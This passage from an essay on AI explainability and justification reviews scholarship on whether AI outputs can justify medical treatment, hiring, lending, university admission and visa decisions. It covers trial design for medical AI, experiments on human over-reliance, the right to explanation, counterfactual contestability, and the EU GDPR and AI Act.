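One proposal is to ask patients for their preferences and build these into the algorithm. Muralidharan and colleagues think this leads to a dilemma, because a questionnaire that covered everything a patient might care about would be too long to use, while a short one would miss things like the birth of a grandchild. Preferences also change, and Alice might learn of the pregnancy after filling in the form.

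Muralidharan and colleagues propose a hypothetical system called Justifiable AI, in which a second program, probably a language model, writes arguments that would justify the first program's recommendation and states which values those arguments depend on. In Alice's case, it might write that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and make those months moderately worse. Bob would check the medical claims. Alice would reply that six months is exactly what she wants and that she can bear the discomfort, and she and Bob would choose chemotherapy. In their proposal, the arguments don't have to match how the first program reached its recommendation, because their purpose is to help Alice compare the options with her values.

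But the argument is independent of the first program, so it may miss the reason for that program's recommendation. As the paper notes earlier, the first program may have recommended palliative care because it predicted that chemotherapy would cause Alice severe pain, or that she would die before the birth even with it. If so, the second program has given her the wrong argument. She can refute it and choose chemotherapy, then suffer severely or die in the fourth month, as the first program had in effect predicted. Bob's check may not catch this, since the first program is worth consulting only if it sometimes predicts better than he does. A justification therefore can't safely omit what the program predicted about Alice, though it can omit how the program weighed values she doesn't share.

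A system could avoid this by giving separate predictions for each treatment, such as the chance that Alice will be alive in six months and the chance of severe pain. The hospital could test these predictions against earlier patients' outcomes. Alice could then apply her own values to them, with Bob's help and without a questionnaire. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt that confining AI to medical facts would solve the problem. They point out that Watson for Oncology already sorted chemotherapy regimens into recommended, not recommended and for consideration, and they expect more systems of this kind. This suggests that the problem will persist, but it doesn't justify building systems that recommend treatments.

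### Testing AI like a drug

If trials can justify using treatments that doctors can't explain, hospitals need to know what a comparable trial of software would involve. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski argue that drug testing can suggest how to study medical AI, but that researchers shouldn't expect its methods to transfer unchanged.

Ratti and Zuchowski draw on work by Kimmelman and London, who say that a drug is not a treatment by itself, since the same molecule may cure people at one dose and poison them at another. Drug research therefore has to discover the right dose and timing, which patients benefit, and which outcomes improve. Ratti and Zuchowski want developers to gather similar information about software. It would include the system's purpose, the conditions in which it works (including its users, equipment and input data), how people measured its performance,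 and which errors they tried hardest to avoid. A trial of sepsis software that prompts doctors to take a second look at a patient doesn't justify using the same software to start antibiotics automatically.

Some trials of medical AI already follow the model of drug trials. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one by Lång and colleagues, who randomly assigned 80,033 women in a breast screening programme to have their mammograms read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. In the first results, published in 2023, the two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and staff had a significantly lighter workload with the AI system. These results support using the AI system to save time without finding fewer cancers. Detection rates don't measure whether women live longer or better, and the researchers planned to study clinical outcomes too.

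The difference between detection and benefit matters because overtreatment is easy to miss. Véliz and colleagues imagine software that learns to diagnose more serious cancer when a scan is unclear and the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, so the software now overestimates the danger for people in that area. A surgeon removes a tumour that would never have harmed the patient, and the patient's good recovery makes the software look right. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised controlled trials, not Durán and Jongsma's reliability indicators, can reveal such errors. Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply in *Response to our reviewers* that their list of indicators is open to additions, so they could add such trials. They also concede that how much weight a black box should have in treatment decisions remains an open question.

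The factory also shows a limit of the analogy. Aspirin works the same way from year to year, but developers retrain software, and the patterns it relies on can disappear even if nobody changes it. Results from one hospital may also not hold at another. Blackman and Veerapen cite a system for detecting eye disease that did better than specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the images unusable. They answer that careful reporting of how developers built and tested a system would reveal such weaknesses, whether or not anyone could explain its outputs. That seems right about the lighting, but people can report only the conditions they have thought of.

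Sokol and colleagues report that researchers seldom test medical AI in real clinical settings on patients whose outcomes are still unknown. Tests on old records can be misleading. Some systems could not work on a ward because they use laboratory results as if doctors had them when the sample was taken, although the results arrive later. Others consider only a patient's state at one moment. In an example from Sokol and colleagues, such a system makes the same prediction for two patients with identical measurements, although one is recovering and ready to go home and the other is getting worse and will soon need critical care.

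A useful trial of sepsis software could randomly assign some wards to use it with a fixed protocol and others to carry on as usual. Assigning whole wards would be better than assigning patients, because a doctor who has seen the software's advice about one patient may treat the next one differently. The researchers would count deaths, organ damage and harm from antibiotics in both groups. The results would include the effects of doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice, which a test of accuracy leaves out.

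Even a trial like this would justify a policy more directly than a decision about one patient. Suppose that 70 per cent of the patients with a flag have the accountant's values and 30 per cent have the violinist's, and that the two groups are equally likely to be ill. Treating all 116 patients in the earlier example would produce a net gain of about 32H, so a trial could show that the policy was better than treating nobody. Asking the patients about their values first, and treating only those with the accountant's, would produce about 45H. Even if the trial succeeded and the doctor was justified in believing the output, she would still be wrong to treat the violinist because of the flag.

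## Can an AI output justify a managerial or official decision?

A doctor and her patient usually both want the patient to recover. The manager wants to fill the post well, while the woman whom the software ranked 112th of 140 wants the job. If he wrongly rejects her, she bears much of the loss. Suppose a bad employee would harm the firm three times as much as a good one would benefit it. By the formula for the treatment threshold, H ÷ (H + B), the manager should hire an applicant only if he is more than 75 per cent confident that she would do well. Unlike the violinist's threshold, which came from her own priorities, the firm's threshold leaves out the applicant's loss. The manager could therefore make the right decision for the firm and still have no reason to give her that she should accept.

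### What the ranking measures

Nobody can directly measure whether someone is a good employee. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that developers have to replace such categories with an observable proxy, which can differ from what people wanted to know. In one of their examples, software used health costs as a proxy for health needs. Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same expected costs, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs, and predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected this.

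The hiring software uses supervisors' ratings of past employees as a proxy for job performance. If supervisors marked down people who left on time to collect their children, the software may rank similar applicants low, however well they work. The firm could compare the ratings with other evidence, such as errors or sales, but it would first have to define good performance.

The firm also never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Suppose that over several years it hires the 200 highest-ranked of 1,400 applicants, and 160 of them do well. This 80 per cent success rate is no evidence that the ranking works, since 80 per cent of the other 1,200 might have done well too. To find out, the firm could hire 50 people at random from below the cut-off. If 20 of them did well, the estimated success rate for everyone below the cut-off would be about 40 per cent (roughly 28 to 54, given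 the small sample). The ranking would then be informative, but about 480 of those 1,200 people would have been good employees.

On those figures, the manager should be only about 60 per cent confident that a low-ranked applicant would do the job badly. He may still be justified in not interviewing her. If he has time for 20 interviews, he needs to believe only that 20 other people have better prospects, which the ranking supports. He could then honestly tell her that there were stronger applications, but not that she was unsuitable. If "did well" means that a supervisor gave a good rating, even the experiment with 50 people does not solve the proxy problem.

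### How recruiters use the advice

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75 per cent of the time. Those with the more accurate system spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the information. Experience helped recruiters who had the less accurate system but hindered those who had the more accurate one, apparently because experienced recruiters were more inclined to think for themselves.

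People also ignore good advice. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice that was right 86 per cent of the time. When the advice contradicted their own answer, they kept their answer 72 per cent of the time. They were right in 53.9 per cent of cases, no better than people without advice, who were right in 55.5 per cent.

A firm that buys more accurate software therefore can't assume that its decisions will improve, and has to measure the decisions themselves. Over-reliance also affects what the firm can tell applicants, because a recruiter who has barely read an application has no opinion of her own to give when the applicant asks why it was rejected.

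Buijsman concludes that for serious decisions, people should avoid systems whose output is nearly the decision itself, so that a human only has to check it. He would allow opaque systems in supporting roles, as long as the person who decides can explain the decision without referring to the system. For example, software might point out relevant experience that the manager had overlooked in an application. The manager could then read about it and form his own view, which would give him reasons he can share. But software that points out strengths in only some applications could still bias his decisions, much as merely mentioning diuretics made doctors more likely to prescribe them.

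### Investments and other business choices

Decisions about shares or products are simpler than decisions about people, because a share or product can't be treated unfairly and the outcomes are often visible. A fund manager who follows a system's advice not to buy a listed share can look up its price a year later, so she can test the advice on the shares she rejected as well as those she bought. A long record of good risk-adjusted returns could justify following advice that nobody can explain, at least until the market changes. A product that a firm never launched is more like the rejected applicant, since nobody will learn how it would have sold.

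The fund manager and her clients mostly want the same thing, though the clients can still ask her to account for their losses. She can answer them by citing the system's record and the risks they agreed to take, whereas the applicant never agreed to anything comparable.

Even so, people don't necessarily use business advice well. Buijsman cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people played a game with financial risks. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led them to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted the information in front of them and their own assessment, which often cost them money and sometimes harmed third parties.

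In 2023, Candelon and colleagues reported an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. Those who used it did 40 per cent better at product innovation, although their ideas were 41 per cent less diverse as a group. On a business problem for which GPT-4 lacked some of the context, they did 23 per cent worse than consultants without it. GPT-4 is obsolete, so these figures don't show how good such advice is now. Brief training in using the model made performance on the business problem worse, which is a less dated finding. Consultants with the training did 29 per cent worse than those without GPT-4, while untrained users did 16 per cent worse. Buijsman suspects that the trained consultants copied its answers more readily.

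### A right to an explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a complex proprietary model that scored teachers, and used it to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) quotes Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher who asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

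Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation. She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as constraints on what decision-makers may do. A constraint counts as a right if it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, does so better than the alternatives would, and imposes only a tolerable burden.

The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", a person's ability to represent her interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution. It includes having some say in the rules, planning ahead to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfairness corrected afterwards. These abilities depend on each other. For example, spending three years gaining a qualification makes little sense if a clerical error could make it worthless and nobody would correct the error.

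Vredenburgh applies the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private firms that distribute goods as important as jobs. She compares the teachers with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and execute without ever naming the charge. Her argument doesn't depend on AI, so a manager who rejected the applicant on a hunch might also owe her an explanation.

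Vredenburgh distinguishes intentional explanations, which give a decision-maker's motivating reasons, from causal and normative ones. She thinks decision-makers owe people causal and normative explanations based on rules, and that experts should help, free of charge, by explaining how a system treats the population as a whole. For the applicant, a causal explanation might be that the ranking gives most weight to recent experience, and she has little of it. A normative explanation would give the firm's reasons for thinking recent experience matters in this job. So Vredenburgh's right to explanation includes a right to a justification.

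### Are good outcomes enough?

Critics reply that if a procedure produces good results, people have no further claim to know how it works. Buijsman connects this reply with Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On this view, a criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a verdict is then justified because the court followed the procedure. Similarly, an accurate hiring system that treats groups fairly could justify individual rejections. Maya Krishnan adds that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, without explaining the model.

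Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes because the explanations people want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from the systems. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. They also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for some automated decisions than for others in similar areas of policy.

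The outcome view is hard to apply to hiring, because nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Unless the firm has hired some low-ranked applicants as an experiment, it can't show that it was right to reject the others. An audit of results by race and sex would help, but it wouldn't reveal that the software had misread the dates of one woman's last job. Karlan and Kugelberg could answer that the firm should let applicants check their data, which is easier than explaining every ranking. That seems right for clerical errors, but it wouldn't help an applicant with correct data whom the software had marked down for an irrelevant reason.

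Buijsman argues that people who care only about outcomes should still want explanations, because institutions improve when people can challenge decisions and find the causes of mistakes. He admits that current methods of explaining AI seldom improve decisions, so his argument is partly a reason to develop better methods. He also defends explanations on other grounds, such as autonomy and the value of a hearing even when it would not change the result.

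Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. On this view, the manager might wrong the applicant by giving her case no thought, even if he would also have rejected her after reading her application carefully.

### Scarce treatments

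Hospitals face a similar dispute when they choose between patients. London's argument for accuracy is most persuasive when a better prediction helps one patient without depriving another, but a liver given to one patient can't go to someone else. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" accuracy?*, accept that accurate predictions help hospitals get the most benefit from scarce resources. They argue that fair allocation also requires accountability, transparency and the avoidance of bias, and therefore systems that people can explain.

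Suppose software predicts that a liver transplant would give one patient nine more years of life and another seven. Giving the liver to the first would save more years. But the second patient may have a worse prognosis because she has been poor all her life. If so, choosing by predicted survival would disadvantage her again, even if the prediction is accurate. The hospital can't use these predictions alone to decide whether justice requires it to correct for this or to give priority to whoever is most ill.

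The hospital could answer much of the second patient's complaint by publishing and defending its criteria, as Babic and colleagues proposed for Tom's place in the kidney queue. It would not have to explain the network's calculations. An explanation would still help if it showed that her postcode had lowered her predicted survival, because the hospital would then know where to look for bias. Rueda and colleagues also deny that accuracy always comes at the expense of explainability, so a hospital may not have to choose between them.

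### Making a decision acceptable

Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, argue that a decision has to be justified in the eyes of the person who receives it. Explaining how the institution reached the decision is not enough to make it acceptable to that person. For example, a bank might explain that it refused a loan because the customer's income was below its threshold. To justify the refusal, it would have to defend the threshold, perhaps by showing that people with lower incomes often took on debts they couldn't repay.

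They describe four kinds of such defence. A technical defence appeals to sound methods, a norm-oriented one to laws or moral standards, and an expressive one to values that the recipient shares. In a communicative defence, both sides exchange arguments. A defence can fail because the institution has chosen a kind that does not address the recipient's complaint.

The main example is admission to French universities. An earlier national system sometimes chose between equally good candidates by lottery, which had no legal basis. In 2018, the state replaced it with Parcoursup, which uses a well-known algorithm for matching students with places. Rejected students make about 23,000 appeals a year to the regional education authorities. A single department may also receive between 500 and 1,000 requests, and staff often send standard replies because they have no time for anything else.

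According to Tajouri and colleagues, the authorities defend the matching algorithm's design and legality, but many rejected students object because they believe a good student deserves a place on the course of her choice. The soundness of the algorithm does not explain why a department preferred other candidates, and its legality does not show that places were awarded on merit.

But people's acceptance of a decision is a poor test of whether it was right. If a course has 100 places and 300 excellent candidates, some of those it rejects may never accept any reason, however fair the choice. People may also accept a bad decision because of a false reason. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an employer that rejects everyone who lives outside an affluent neighbourhood and claims to be supporting the local economy. The claim sounds reasonable but may conceal discrimination. Tajouri and colleagues say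 elsewhere that a justification should offer reasons a reasonable person could accept even if she disagreed with the outcome. This is a better standard, but the employer example shows that the reasons must also be true and that the employer must apply them consistently.

### Justifiability in place of transparency

In the Justifiable AI proposed for Alice's chemotherapy, a second program would write arguments for the first program's recommendations. Defenders of this approach now argue for "algorithmic justifiability" in general, meaning a system's ability to help people understand why its decisions are correct. They claim justifiability serves fairness, planning, trust and the ability to challenge decisions at least as well as transparency about how the system works, so transparency would be unnecessary.

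On fairness, they discuss a bank whose software rejects a black applicant with a credit score of 680 and states as its reason that his score is below 720. The software usually rejects similar white applicants only if their scores are below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so the rejection looks acceptable on its own. An auditor who compared the stated reasons across many applicants would find the inconsistency without looking inside the software. They think the procedure would be fair if a banker applied one standard to everyone, even if the software had reached its recommendations in some other way.

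They make a similar argument about planning. An applicant can't change his race, so learning that it lowered his score doesn't help him get a loan. It would help him more to know a reasonable standard that the bank will actually apply, such as a minimum credit score. As for trust, a banker who understands the reasons for a decision can take responsibility for it. Bad recommendations should also be harder to defend without a mistake of fact or logic, which an expert might notice.

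This works less well when there are many possible reasons. Nearly all of the 140 applicants have some weakness, and a program could accurately list one woman's lack of management experience and another's gap between jobs. Both reasons might be relevant to the post, but the ranking could still depend on the applicants' surnames. An auditor would have to check whether applying the stated standards to all 140 applications produced a similar ranking. Rerunning the software with only the surnames changed would be a more direct test, but it would test what causes the ranking.

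Defenders of justifiability also hold that an applicant can properly challenge a decision only for failing to meet the right standards, whatever software was used to reach it. They think a fair system for predicting repayment may use race, because past injustice has left racial groups with different chances of repaying. Many people would reject this, and American law forbids lenders to discriminate by race in granting credit. An applicant refused because of his race has a complaint even if someone can find another good reason to refuse him. Showing that a decision is justifiable is therefore a better answer to the complaint that it was wrong than to the complaint that it was based on race.

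### What can a counterfactual help someone contest?

Huang and Grote ask when a counterfactual explanation gives someone grounds to demand that an institution revoke or review its decision. They require only enough evidence of a serious possible error to trigger a review, not proof that the decision was wrong. They call this contestability and distinguish it from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision next time.

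Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took personality tests. To contest a rejection, he needs to know that he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test. He also has to show that his disorder affected his score and was irrelevant to the job. Good reports from earlier employers could support this. Another applicant who would also have got an interview with a better score, but who has no such reports, might have no case.

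Several counterfactuals can be true at once. An applicant called Kenji might have got the job with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. The first is useful for recourse and the second for contesting the decision. An employer that only has to provide one will probably prefer the first. Huang and Grote think Kenji should be able to use the second even if the software treats a year's experience as the smaller change.

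Checking each forbidden characteristic separately may not be enough. A woman who is not white might still have been rejected if only her race or only her sex had been different, but not if both had been. With n characteristics that each have two values, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of changes to test, which is 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find some errors. Huang and Grote imagine that a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records exaggerate her debts. If the bank told her what debt-to-income ratio would have been enough, and she knew hers was already lower, she would discover the mistake. But the bank might tell her about a different factor, and it would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it was correct.

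They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The woman ranked 112th could ask where she would have ranked with a different surname. An answer of 109th would tell her little, but 15th would be strong evidence of a problem. The test could still miss discrimination that works through her school or address, since those would stay the same.

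Case workers cost money, and unlimited questions could reveal private data or let people reconstruct the model and game it. Huang and Grote leave open how much expense and risk is reasonable. They also assume that the software alone makes the decision. If a manager considers other things besides the ranking, showing that an applicant would have ranked higher under different conditions doesn't establish that he would have interviewed her.

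### When the decision-maker is the state

Someone who loses a visa can't turn to another government the way a rejected job applicant can usually turn to another firm. In *Beyond Transparency: Democratizing Algorithmic Governance*, Pamuk discusses the American "Catch and Revoke" policy of 2025, under which the State Department used AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. The government reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. It gave the students no evidence against them and did not explain how it was using AI in these decisions.

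Pamuk thinks counterfactuals can help people get what they want while giving the state more power over them. She imagines child protection software telling parents that they could keep their child if they moved house or had mental health treatment. The parents would have little choice but to obey, whether or not the advice made sense to them. Publishing technical details, by contrast, gives power to experts who can interpret them but whom the public can't hold to account.

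She thinks governments should justify the whole system to the public, in terms people can understand, by showing how it distributes benefits and burdens and whether this meets standards set through politics. Loi and colleagues would justify the stadium's face recognition in a similar way, but with less emphasis on democratic control. Her approach suits questions such as whether a government should search students' posts at all. But even an excellent public case for the policy would not justify revoking the visa of a student whom the software has confused with someone else. That student needs to see the post that the software attributed to her.

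### What the law requires

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects generally have the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right to information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

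The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. Saying how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must disclose it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. This duty to explain is meant to help people contest decisions, but it does not require the company to show that its result was right.

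These rules may apply even to a manager who simply interviews the top 20 and makes the final decision himself. In 2023, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated producing a score as an automated decision in itself if someone else draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act expressly covers decisions that people base on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Those elements might include the manager's reasons, but Article 86 does not require the reasons to be good.

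Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on their chapter to determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear whether the applicant could rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people to the specific principal reasons why a lender refused them credit. The lender can't just say that they failed to reach the required score. But under the official commentary, it need not describe how or why a factor counted against them, so it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The regulation requires only a very limited causal explanation. The lender doesn't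 have to defend its use of length of residence, although the separate ban on discrimination limits which factors it may use.

California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions requires a person to be involved in the decision. A ban of this kind doesn't in itself require an explanation or a justification, but it ensures that a fired worker has someone to ask for both. That person may have nothing to tell her if, like many of the recruiters with the more accurate system, he mostly left the work to the software instead of examining her case.
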